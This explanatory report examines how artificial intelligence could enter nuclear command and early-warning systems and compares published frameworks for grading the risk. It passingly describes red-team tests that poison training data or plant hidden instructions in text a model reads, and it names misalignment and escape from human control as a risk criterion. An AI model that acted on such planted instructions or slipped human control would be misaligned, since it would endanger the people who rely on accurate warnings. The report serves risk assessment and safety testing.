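# Assessing the risks of artificial intelligence in nuclear weapons systems

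## Nuclear command, AI and the parts of a risk assessment

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, links, people and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and passes orders to its forces. The United States is replacing much of its Cold War NC3 equipment as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence. Since the late 2010s, analysts have tried to work out how the combination affects the risk of nuclear war. They have little evidence because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and governments keep secret most of the information that would show how their systems perform under strain.

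More is publicly known about the American nuclear command system than about any other. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that it contains more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the five jobs they do together, taken from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review: detecting and describing an attack, adapting strike plans, letting the president confer with advisers, getting presidential orders to the forces, and managing those forces from day to day. Most of the equipment is also used for ordinary military operations.

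The nuclear command system must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. A new lock or an extra check makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it can also make an authorised one slower or less certain. Many arguments about AI are about this trade-off.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguishes nuclear command from NC3. Nuclear command is the president's authority over the weapons, and NC3 is the means of exercising it. A government can promise to keep that authority in human hands and still let software shape nearly everything the president hears.

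Nuclear states organise command differently. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast system under a single decision-maker, according to Saltini and colleagues. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to work around. India and Pakistan put collective bodies in charge and keep their command hubs near the political centre, which raises the worry that a single attack or fault could disable the whole system.

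### One warning, minute by minute

Hays puts the warning time for a Russian intercontinental missile attack on the United States at 15 to 30 minutes, and at only a few minutes for some missiles fired from submarines or from nearby. The US government publishes no timetable for the steps between launch and impact, so the figures below combine missile flight times with estimates in the open literature. Many of these estimates come from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who spent decades studying launch procedures. The figures are rough, and the steps overlap.

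| Step | Time the step has | Minutes since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the rocket plumes | About 1 minute | 1–2 |
| Officers make a first assessment | Up to 3 minutes | 4–5 |
| Ground radars confirm the missiles | 1–2 minutes | About 10 |
| Commanders confer with and brief the president | 1–3 minutes | 10–13 |
| The president decides | About 6 minutes | Up to 20 |
| The order goes out and silo missiles leave | About 5 minutes | Up to 25 |
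| First warheads land | – | 25–30 |

The first sign of a launch would probably come from the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor. Software on the ground raises an alert if the signal exceeds preset thresholds. This is the start of early warning, the part of NC3 that detects a launch, confirms it and describes the attack.

American procedure requires two independent kinds of sensor to agree, so that a fault or an odd reflection in one is not mistaken for an attack. In practice this means waiting for radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland, which detect the missiles only once they rise above the horizon. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only after two systems agree, whereas Hays thinks the satellite signal alone might be enough to wake the president. The two accounts are consistent if the rule governs how far officers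 may trust a warning but not whom they may call about it.

Meanwhile, officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, ask the sensor sites whether their equipment is working and report how confident they are. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon collects the reports. A series of conference calls follows, with early ones to judge the warning data, then a missile attack conference to coordinate a response, and finally one to oversee the sending of orders.

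The president joins from wherever he is. A military aide who stays close by carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment, and the president identifies himself with codes from a card called the "biscuit". He chooses from a library of prepared strikes or from options that planners have adapted to the crisis. Advisers may argue with him, but the decision is his alone. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. After the president decides, the order goes out as a short coded message and launch crews check the codes. Missiles in silos launch within minutes, and nobody can recall them after that.

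Launch on warning means ordering retaliation on the evidence of sensors, before anything has exploded. The pressure to do so comes from silo-based missiles, because an enemy knows where the silos are and could destroy the missiles within half an hour. Hays sets out two alternatives: launching under attack, after the first detonations, or riding out the whole strike before retaliating, mainly with submarines. (American officials have often said "launch under attack" for what others call launch on warning.) US plans contain elements of all three, and the US government deliberately does not say which it would follow.

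The choice between riding out an attack and launching on warning greatly affects the risk from a false alarm. A president who waits will learn within half an hour that the alarm was false, because no missiles land, but one who launches on warning has to act on the warning alone.

### Five false alarms

Warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. Five cases come up again and again in the literature.

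On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a mass missile attack. Its beams had bounced off the moon, which was rising over Norway, and its designers had not written a rule to discard echoes from so far away. Officers at NORAD doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day, and no warheads arrived.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command centres showed a full-scale Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing. They ended the alarm after about six minutes.

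On 3 June 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed in a communications device at NORAD and began putting the digit 2 where messages should have shown zero missiles. Displays showed two incoming missiles, then hundreds and thousands, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers stood the bombers down because the numbers on different displays did not match and the sensors had detected no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely detect five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars later detected no missiles.

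On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian rocket launched to study the northern lights and thought it might be a missile from a submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the rocket's path took it clear of Russia.

These cases have different implications for AI. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked, but the fault lay between them and the screens, so better missile recognition would not have helped. In 1960 and 1983 the sensor data were misleading. Better software might have recognised the moon or the clouds, or it might have reported an attack with equal confidence. In 1995 the crews detected a real rocket but had not received the notice of its launch. Each alarm ended because people had other information to weigh against it.

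### Three kinds of AI

"Artificial intelligence" covers software that works in quite different ways, and a claim about one kind often fails for another.

The oldest kind of AI consists of hand-written rules. A programmer might specify that a heat source above a certain brightness, moving along a ballistic path, should raise an alert. Engineers can read and test these rules one by one, but the rules fail in situations the programmer did not anticipate, as happened with the moon at Thule. Although many people would no longer call such rules AI, they account for most of the automation that outsiders can identify in NC3.

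Developers train a classifier by collecting sensor records, labeling each one as a missile or something else, and running a procedure that adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the output agrees with the labels. The classifier then gives each new signal a score, and people choose the score above which a signal counts as a missile. A lower threshold catches more real launches but produces more false alarms. Engineers can measure the error rate on data similar to the training data, but they cannot work out the classifier's reasoning by inspecting the numbers. Data are a particular problem for nuclear warning because developers have test flights, space launches and simulations to use, but no recording of a nuclear attack.

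Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue a passage of text by training on enormous quantities of writing, and further training teaches them to follow instructions. They can summarise a hundred intelligence reports or draft a list of options, so their natural place would be decision support, meaning tools that inform the people who decide. With access to other software, they can also act as agents, carrying out a task over many steps. They sometimes produce fluent statements that are false, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. In September 2025, Shanahan judged them too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved a good deal since then, which weakens his objection about brittleness more than the one about opacity.

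### What was in place in late 2026

Nuclear command systems use rule-based automation. Saltini and colleagues list software that characterises threats from raw sensor data, systems that report the readiness of nuclear forces, command-centre tools that set out options and their consequences, and programs that compose coded launch messages once a person has decided to launch. None of these makes the launch decision itself. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes today's early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data. Public descriptions of preset thresholds suggest hand-written rules, though outsiders cannot check what other software is running.

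Trained classifiers have reached missile defence, which shares sensors with early warning but has a different purpose. Defense One (2025) reported that some parts of missile defence, such as target warning, already had AI elements, while AI-enabled fire control was still a concept. For early warning itself, the public record contains only projects that were planned or in development. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. She also reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, has announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

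Such a project must be certified before it can become part of the nuclear warning system. In certification, the Pentagon checks that a component will do exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. The rules are secret. Hays reports that new satellite networks, some commercial and some using AI, are being launched faster than anyone can settle how to certify them or how much weight to give their data relative to data from certified satellites.

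No public source shows a large language model inside NC3. However, OpenAI has given cleared researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories access to its models, and Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees those laboratories, to evaluate a model in the nuclear domain. Saltini and colleagues conclude from these arrangements and from official statements that integration into NC3 has highly likely begun. The laboratories' involvement looks like weak evidence for this, since they design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning system or pass on orders. In the same primer, they also predict that the next version of a naval data link will probably contain AI, although BAE Systems, the company developing it, mentions no AI in its description. That prediction is conjecture, and they acknowledge that they rely on inference where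 the facts are secret.

*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article published in The New Republic in June 2026, gives a better example of AI close to nuclear decisions. It describes Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decision-making. One of the company's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 of them (78 per cent) proved accurate. That percentage is hard to use without knowing how many of the roughly 7,000 errors were false alarms and how many were missed events. Company officials say their tools once helped to calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

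Official intentions for AI go further than the publicly visible hardware. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making, and spoke of adopting it into the nuclear systems architecture, always with a human in the loop. This seems at odds with what Shanahan wrote six months later, that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Either Shanahan defined NC3 very narrowly or he read Cotton's testimony as an aspiration.

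A similar question of boundaries explains why two accounts from 2026 differ. In June the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said progress on nuclear uses had not stopped, citing the cybersecurity of NC3 as an example. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* said that integration was under way in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

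The two lists overlap almost entirely. Scharre and Depp treat intelligence analysis as an ordinary military use of AI, which the Pentagon is pursuing ahead of nuclear uses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, counts it as part of the nuclear enterprise because it affects how leaders read a warning. The Initiative names no particular nuclear system that contains AI, and the uses it describes as already visible are from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Scharre and Depp's description better fits the public evidence about what runs inside American NC3. The wider definition may still be the right one for assessing risk, since a president's understanding of a crisis also depends on information from outside NC3.

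Much less is publicly known about the other nuclear states. Claims that one of them has put a trained classifier into its warning system, or a language model into its war planning, are guesses for now.

### Risk as three questions

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two engineers who worked on the safety of nuclear reactors, gave the definition of risk that most technical assessments still use. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) they proposed that to ask about a risk is to ask three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be if it did. An answer takes the form of a list,

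R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩},

in which sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. The risk is the whole list. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common habit of multiplying probability by damage and reporting the product.

Suppose, for illustration, that one scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people, while another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance and would kill 100 million. Both come to 100 expected deaths a year, but few governments would treat them alike, and a safeguard against one might do nothing about the other.

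No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an entry for everything the assessors had not thought of, with its own probability. That entry may be small for a reactor, whose components are known, but it could make up most of the risk in a nuclear crisis between frightened governments.

AI can change every part of the list. For example, software that discards false missile tracks, if it works, lowers the probability that officers will mistake a satellite launch for an attack. It also adds new scenarios, in which the software discards a real launch or an enemy learns what it ignores. An assessment of AI therefore has to compare the list for the system with the software to the list for the system without it, which also carries risks, as the five false alarms show. The size of the damage gets the least attention of the three questions. Many studies stop at the first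 nuclear detonation and so do not distinguish between one detonation and a thousand.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Scenarios also differ in what the people in charge intended. Accidental escalation begins with a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act that nobody in authority intended. If the faulty chip of 1980 had led a president to order a launch, the escalation would have been accidental, even though the president would have given the order deliberately.

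Inadvertent escalation begins when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. Hays notes that a family of American communications satellites built and certified to carry nuclear orders carries mostly conventional traffic. An enemy might disable one to hamper a conventional campaign, and Washington might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming, even if no machine had malfunctioned.

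In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly escalates because it expects to gain, or to lose less than it otherwise would. Shanahan worries about AI that could reliably track an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, depends chiefly on these weapons. A state that believed it could destroy them all might strike first in a crisis, and its opponent, fearing this, might strike even earlier.

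The main approaches to assessment differ in what they examine. Some analysts grade each use of AI by its place in the nuclear system, because they consider software that sorts maintenance records less worrying than software that confirms an attack. Others set a numerical limit on the yearly chance of an accidental launch and ask designers to show that they stay under it. A third group distrusts any study of single components and examines the whole organisation, including its habits, pressures and hidden connections. A fourth starts outside nuclear command, with conventional war, cyber operations or disinformation, and traces how a crisis could escalate to nuclear use. A fifth considers how much safety AI could add and what harm could come from not using it.

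## Grading each use of AI by its place in the nuclear system

"AI in nuclear systems" covers very different uses. NC3 could include both a program that finds a working radio link and one used to warn a president of incoming missiles, but a single assessment of the two would not help anyone decide whether to install either. Some analysts therefore give a separate grade to each integration point, a specific function in or near NC3 where an AI system is or could be used.

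### Five uses, three questions

In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Jill Hruby and Nina Miller examined the main possible uses of AI in nuclear weapons systems over about the next ten years. Hruby, an engineer, had run Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, and became the Energy Department's under secretary for nuclear security just before the paper came out. Four of the uses were within NC3 (reliable communication, early warning, decision support and automated retaliation), and one was outside it, nuclear weapons that would find their own way to a target. For each use, Hruby and Miller assessed the benefits, the technical risks and the effect on strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces.

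They plot the uses on a chart with risk on one axis and benefit on the other. Colours show the effect on stability, from green for stabilising to red for destabilising, and the positions are only relative. The table below follows the verdicts in their text. Early warning has two rows because the verdict depends on the sensors.

| Use | Expected benefit | Technical risk | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
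| Reliable communication | Detects hacking and reroutes messages around damage | Lowest in NC3, though hackers could attack the AI itself | Probably stabilising |
| Early warning with today's satellites and radars | A faster and fuller picture of an attack | Significant: few data to train on, and errors that people may not notice in time | Probably stabilising if states manage the risks |
| Early warning with new sensor networks | Tracks hypersonic missiles and spots launch preparations | Significant, with even fewer data | Mixed, and possibly very destabilising |
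| Decision support | A clearer view of a crisis and of the possible responses | Relatively low, but errors can enter from conventional systems | Probably stabilising |
| Automated retaliation | Retaliation even if leaders are dead or cut off | Highest in NC3 | Destabilising |
| Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | Evade defences and obstacles | High | Destabilising on balance |

Communication gets the best grade. Today's networks survive damage mainly by having spare paths through space, air and ground. AI that monitored every link could pick the best path and set up a new one when an attack destroyed the old. Hruby and Miller argue that this would make a crisis safer, because leaders who can still reach their forces after an attack have less reason to escalate. AI could also spot intruders in the network, though attackers could feed it false data or tamper with its algorithms. Hruby and Miller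 advise armed forces to try such software on less critical military networks first.

The grade for AI in early warning depends on the sensors. With existing satellites and radars, AI could combine readings faster and compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches from the same place. This would give leaders more time, or at least more complete information. The danger is that the AI could be wrong. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the AI's output before it takes effect, might not catch the error, because real data are scarce and there may not be time to work out an independent result.

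New sensors change the assessment of how risky it is to use AI. Hypersonic missiles manoeuvre in flight and ground radars detect them late, so the Pentagon has considered tracking them with a large network of satellites. The network could produce more data than people can process. Software would have to guess a missile's target from its path so far, and the guess would improve as the flight went on, but there would be less time left to act on it. Developers would also have to train the software largely on simulated flights, because they have data from few real ones.

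Even if this worked, Washington and Moscow would disagree about whether it made them safer. Washington would see it as restoring lost warning time, while Moscow, which says it built the missiles to get past American defences, would see it as a tool for shooting them down. A related use, scanning satellite images for mobile launchers preparing to fire, would give its owner advance notice. But China and North Korea rely on such launchers to survive a first strike, and they might respond by building more missiles or adopting launch on warning.

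Decision support is harder to grade. Hruby and Miller imagine software that could, for example, establish that no large attack was under way while panic was spreading on social media. Their summary calls this use relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, but their final comparison puts it with early warning among the uses whose risks need close attention. The second judgement looks sounder because of a problem they describe themselves. The Pentagon planned to connect NC3 to a new command network for conventional forces, which most observers expected to contain AI. An AI error in the conventional network could then spread to the nuclear system, however carefully engineers had tested that system.

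At the other extreme is automated retaliation, which they advise states to avoid because a mistake could itself be a nuclear attack.

A fully autonomous nuclear weapon would change course, avoid interceptors and identify its target without human help. None existed in 2021. Russia was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, but Hruby and Miller thought it was probably only semi-autonomous and would travel to a place chosen in advance. Such weapons could reassure their owner that retaliation would get through, which might be stabilising. But an opponent could not predict what they would do and might assume the worst. False GPS signals can also send an unmanned vehicle off course. Hruby and Miller suggest banning fully autonomous versions but leaving room for some partly autonomous ones once the technology is proven.

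### Saltini's grid

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) lists criteria for assessing AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) instead of giving a general verdict. Alice Saltini, who later co-wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's primer on NC3, was then at the European Leadership Network, a pan-European think tank. Her project brought together experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and she wanted those states to have a common way of judging an AI model before putting it into NC3. She separated the technology's inherent risks from those that depend on where and how a state uses it.

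The technological risks have five headings:

- **Transparency**: how far people can understand how the model reached its output.
- **Generalisability**: how well the model adapts to different tasks, subjects and methods.
- **Performance**: how well it does its job, as measured by benchmarks.
- **Scalability**: how well it keeps up or improves its performance with more data and computing power.
- **Reliability**: how prone it is to confident false outputs (often called hallucinations), to hacking, and to misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from human values or escapes human control.

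Generalisability, performance and scalability measure ability, but Saltini argues that they belong in a list of risks because models bring new dangers as they grow and improve, particularly if nobody can see how they work. However, a missile classifier that makes few errors is safer than one that makes many. A high mark for performance should therefore sometimes lower the overall risk, and the grid has no rule for when it does.

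The integration risks have two headings. One is the impact of the function that the AI would perform, on four levels.

| Impact | Saltini's examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of systems, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, strengthening cyber defences, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, spotting launch preparations, identifying targets |
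| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

The other is autonomy, which has three levels. Light automation means software takes over one task. A semi-autonomous system does more, but people still have to make the crucial decisions. A fully autonomous system decides and acts on its own.

Based on this grid, Saltini proposes that the five states agree to a moratorium on putting the most advanced models, especially large language models and other general-purpose models, into the parts of NC3 where integration is riskiest. The moratorium would last until the technology was "entirely interpretable" and its technical risks were solved. A scoring system, which she leaves for later work, would determine which models count as high-risk. For less risky models, she recommends talks on keeping people in control.

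The condition for ending the pause is very demanding. Saltini (2025) acknowledges in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that no current technique makes a large, complex model interpretable without some loss of performance. Unless that changes, the pause amounts to a permanent ban on the most capable models. It would also cover AI for decision support, which her 2023 study found that all five states saw value in. The states would have to begin the pause on trust, because none can easily inspect the software inside another's NC3, and Saltini hoped that the pause itself would prompt discussion of verification.

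A narrow reading of the moratorium would instead leave out some dangerous systems. Saltini notes that a specialised image-recognition model can also be dangerous if it is opaque and unreliable and analysts use it on satellite images. A ban that named only language models and related models would not cover it, so much depends on the scoring system, which she did not supply.

### Two tools, graded

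Two invented tools show how the grid works. The first is a small trained model that monitors military communication links and chooses a path for each message. The second is a large language model that reads reports from satellites, radars and duty officers during a missile alert and gives leaders a one-paragraph summary. The grades are illustrative.

| Criterion | Rerouting tool | Warning summariser |
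|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Fair: engineers can log each choice and compare it with a simpler method | Poor: nobody can reliably trace why it kept one detail and dropped another |
| Generalisability | Narrow | Very broad |
| Performance | Easy to measure: a message arrives on time or it does not | Hard to measure: no record of a real nuclear attack exists |
| Scalability | Limited | High |
| Reliability | An attacker could feed it false readings about which links work | It can invent or omit facts, and an attacker could plant misleading text |
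| Impact | Low | Unclear: moderate or high |
| Autonomy | Light or full | Semi-autonomous |

The rerouting tool gets a good grade, and Hruby and Miller would agree. Its autonomy grade is puzzling, though, because Saltini's scale combines how much the software does with whether a person has to approve it. The tool counts as light because it automates one task, but as fully autonomous because it acts without anyone's approval.

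The middle level, semi-autonomous operation, raises a similar difficulty because it depends on which decisions count as crucial. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US military's Northern Command, argued for a human on the loop in missile detection, meaning a person who supervises the software but does not have to approve each result. If detection counts as a crucial decision, his proposal goes beyond semi-autonomous operation. If only the launch order counts, much of the warning system could run by itself and still get the middle grade.

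The summariser's impact is the more important uncertainty, because Saltini does not list summaries of warning data. If summarising is a form of sensor analysis, its impact is moderate and the moratorium might not apply. If it counts as advice in a crisis, its impact is high and the moratorium would rule the tool out.

There is a good case for the higher grade. Suppose satellites report five missiles while the working ground radars report none and one radar is down for repair. The model could write that satellites have detected five missiles and radar confirmation is pending, or that satellites have detected five missiles but no working radar has detected any. Both sentences are defensible and neither includes a recommendation, but a president with six minutes to decide would probably react to them very differently.

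In 2025 Saltini added redundancy to her criteria, meaning whether something else can do the job if the AI fails. A rerouting tool is safer if it can fall back on fixed paths than if it has replaced them. An AI-written summary is safer if leaders also hear directly from the officers who run the sensors. Her underlying test is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences, so the same model can pass or fail depending on the system around it.

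### The line between moderate and high

The grid is least clear about sensors. Analysing sensor data counts as moderate and spotting launch preparations counts as high, but software that searches satellite images for launchers leaving their shelters does both. Saltini does not explain how to distinguish the two uses.

She describes impact partly by the consequences of a glitch. By that measure the order looks wrong, because officers have minutes to correct a false report that missiles are in the air but may have hours to correct a false report that launchers are moving. The order makes more sense if impact includes the threat that working software poses to an opponent's second-strike capability. Hruby and Miller's scheme separates technical risk from effect on stability. That seems better, since engineers can reduce the chance of a glitch by testing, but testing won't reassure a country whose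 launchers have become easy to find.

The five false alarms described earlier offer a rough check on the grades. Those of 1960 and 1983 arose in sensor analysis, which Saltini grades moderate. The test scenario of 1979 is closest to the grid's entry for training, and the faulty chip of 1980 is closest to its entry for communication paths, both of which are graded low. None of the five began in a function graded high or very high.

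The comparison is loose, because none of these systems contained modern AI and a broken chip differs from software that chooses between links. All five alarms ended without a launch, which may support the lower grades, but that outcome depended on people having other information. The 2023 grid has no criterion for whether such information will be available, so the later addition of redundancy is important.

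### Questions and tests

After grading its systems, a defence ministry still has to decide what to do about the worrying ones. In *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, Bianco and Paul (2024) offer measures that a government could begin without waiting for negotiations. Their framework covers AI and five other technologies: drones and other autonomous systems, anti-satellite weapons, cyber operations, deepfakes and quantum technology. They consider all six because they think the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate ones. For example, a hacked sensor and a faked video that seemed to confirm each other might convince officials who would have doubted either alone.

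The framework divides the risks into three groups. Technological risks include malfunction and hacking. Operational risks arise when people use the technology, and include too much trust in it and too little training. Strategic risks concern relations between states, such as the pressure to deploy an untested system because a rival might do so first. The framework then matches particular failure modes, the ways a system or its users can go wrong, with two kinds of remedy. The first is guardrails, which are recommended policies, training and public pledges. The second is a self-assessment checklist for governments that are reluctant to adopt guardrails but might be willing to audit themselves.

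The checklist in the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* consists of open questions. Officials assess malfunction by asking which functions need a backup and how well it would work in an emergency. On overreliance, they ask whether any measurable sign would show that operators had come to depend on the software, and what would trigger an audit of an automated decision. On training, they ask whether personnel would recognise the signs of a hacked system. The guardrails include regular technology assessments, fail-safe reviews of weapons and warning systems, and a public promise to keep AI out of NC3 unless it is "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy".

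These questions are sensible, but many concern how comprehensive or effective a measure is and give no standard for comparison, so a complacent ministry could complete the checklist without changing anything. Most of the questions on malfunction and operators also address one weakness at a time, even though Bianco and Paul built the framework around combinations.

Testing would give firmer answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* is a policy memo for the US government that describes three kinds of test:

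1. Testers would measure how often the software produces false outputs under a wide range of realistic conditions. Public benchmarks are not enough, because the test data should resemble what the software would meet in service, and those data may be highly secret.
2. Operators would use the software while tired, distracted or under pressure. This would help to reveal automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence speaks against it.
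3. A team would attack the system by known methods, such as corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in the text it reads, and observe how both the software and its operators behaved.

Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration and other agencies would write the framework together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. The Federation of American Scientists also wants stricter oversight for some uses than for others. Software that models how warheads age could leak secrets if poorly protected, but early warning and decision support need closer oversight because a failure there could contribute directly to escalation.

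Such tests could measure the risk from the warning summariser, which the grid describes only with a word. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model drops an important caveat in 4 of 100 exercises. Rested officers notice all four omissions, but officers at the end of a night shift notice only one. The model's error rate is 4 per cent in both cases, so a test of the software alone would miss that the rate of errors reaching the president rises from zero to 3 per cent when officers are tired.

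The memo contains no pass mark, so someone would still have to decide whether 3 per cent was acceptable. Exercises also cannot fully reproduce the fear and confusion of a real attack. But an error rate measured under known conditions is better evidence than a ministry's opinion that its safeguards are robust.

### Whether governments have adopted a framework

Governments have been more willing to promise that people will make the final decision than to commit to grading the software that informs it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Federation of American Scientists cites that provision and points out that AI raises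 problems beyond keeping a human in the loop.

In February 2025 Saltini wrote that no international forum was dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons, and she urged the European Union to fund research that could lead to agreed thresholds. The Federation's proposal, which came after Congress had passed section 1638, implies that the United States still had no standard framework of this kind. None of the works discussed here names a government that has adopted one. Whether any government has done so by late 2026 is unconfirmed, and adoption might be hard to detect because a ministry could use Bianco and Paul's checklist without telling anyone.

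### Weights, combinations and newer models

Neither Hruby and Miller's chart nor Saltini's grid has a method for combining several grades into one, which matters because reasonable methods give different results. In an invented example, a ministry scores impact from 1 to 4, autonomy from 1 to 3 and technological risk from 1 to 5. A language model that plays the enemy in training exercises gets 1 for impact, 1 for autonomy and 5 for technological risk. A simple classifier that sorts missile tracks gets 2 on each.

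| System | Impact | Autonomy | Technological risk | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for training | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Missile-track classifier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The training model ranks as the greater risk if the ministry adds the scores, but the classifier does if it multiplies them. Multiplying seems more accurate here because an unreliable model does little damage in a role where errors have little effect. But the scores are only ranks, so the grid doesn't show whether the step from high to very high impact is as large as the step from low to moderate, or a thousand times larger.

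Combinations of systems pose a deeper problem. For example, a rerouting tool might classify the link to a radar station as unreliable and send the station's reports by a slower path. A sensor-analysis tool, receiving nothing from the radar, would then give more weight to satellite data, and a summariser could report that all available sensors agree. Each tool would have worked as designed, but the independent check that American procedure requires would be gone, even though two of the three tools were graded no higher than moderate.

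Hruby and Miller warn about mistakes entering NC3 from conventional systems, and Saltini warns that AI in a neighbouring intelligence platform could affect a nuclear decision even if there is no AI inside NC3. Their schemes nevertheless grade each function separately. An assessor could compensate by mapping how information flows and raising the grade of any tool that feeds a more important one. In a densely connected system, though, that might give most tools a high grade and barely distinguish between them.

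Some of the schemes will go out of date faster than others. Hruby and Miller wrote before ChatGPT appeared, with hand-written rules and machine learning in mind, and did not discuss language models. Saltini discussed them and meant her grid to work for future models too. The integration grades should last longest, since a false missile warning is dangerous whatever kind of software produces it. The technological grades need regular revision because a hallucination rate measured in 2023 is of little use for judging a model released in 2026.

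Newer systems are also harder to assign to a single integration point. Within one task, an AI agent might check the health of a network (low impact), read sensor reports (moderate impact) and draft options for a commander (high impact). The cautious approach is to grade the agent by the highest-impact function it could perform, including any its designers did not plan for.

Some of these criticisms overstate what the researchers claim for their schemes. Saltini calls hers an "initial framework" and asks the five states to develop it. Bianco and Paul say that their list of risks is incomplete and encourage governments to add to it. Hruby and Miller want more research and testing before any state puts even the uses they consider safest into a nuclear system.

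The approach works well as a first sorting of the extreme cases. Hruby and Miller, like Saltini, place rerouting near the safe end and automated retaliation at the dangerous end, for reasons that do not depend on exact scores. The approach helps much less with sensor analysis and warning summaries, where a small change in how an assessor describes the task can change the grade. The known American early-warning projects, such as software to filter out false missile tracks, fall in this uncertain middle. Saltini and Pan have also proposed a numerical limit on accidental launch, which would give designers a fixed standard to meet.

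## Setting a numerical limit on accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) proposed that nuclear states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 a year, and show that their systems stay below it. The paper appeared about three weeks after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two leaders did not address how often the humans in control might launch by mistake.

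Yanliang Pan works on AI and nuclear energy at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in the United States. The proposal applies methods from reactor safety to nuclear command. He and Saltini object to relying on promises of human control for several reasons. States have no simple way to verify one another's promises. Operators may trust a machine too much, or so little that they hesitate when speed is critical. Errors can also spread unnoticed through a complex system before anyone has to approve anything. Above all, a promise does not limit the risk, since two states could both keep it while one runs a thousand times the risk of the other.

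Saltini had changed her position since proposing her moratorium in 2023. She and Pan now argued that rules excluding certain types of advanced AI or requiring a human in the loop create a false sense of security, because neither kind of rule guarantees that the risk stays below any particular level. A numerical limit would apply equally to a command system that runs on floppy disks and one that runs on the latest AI. This matters because states will probably use AI in different ways, and a state that feels strategically weaker may accept more risk in return for speed.

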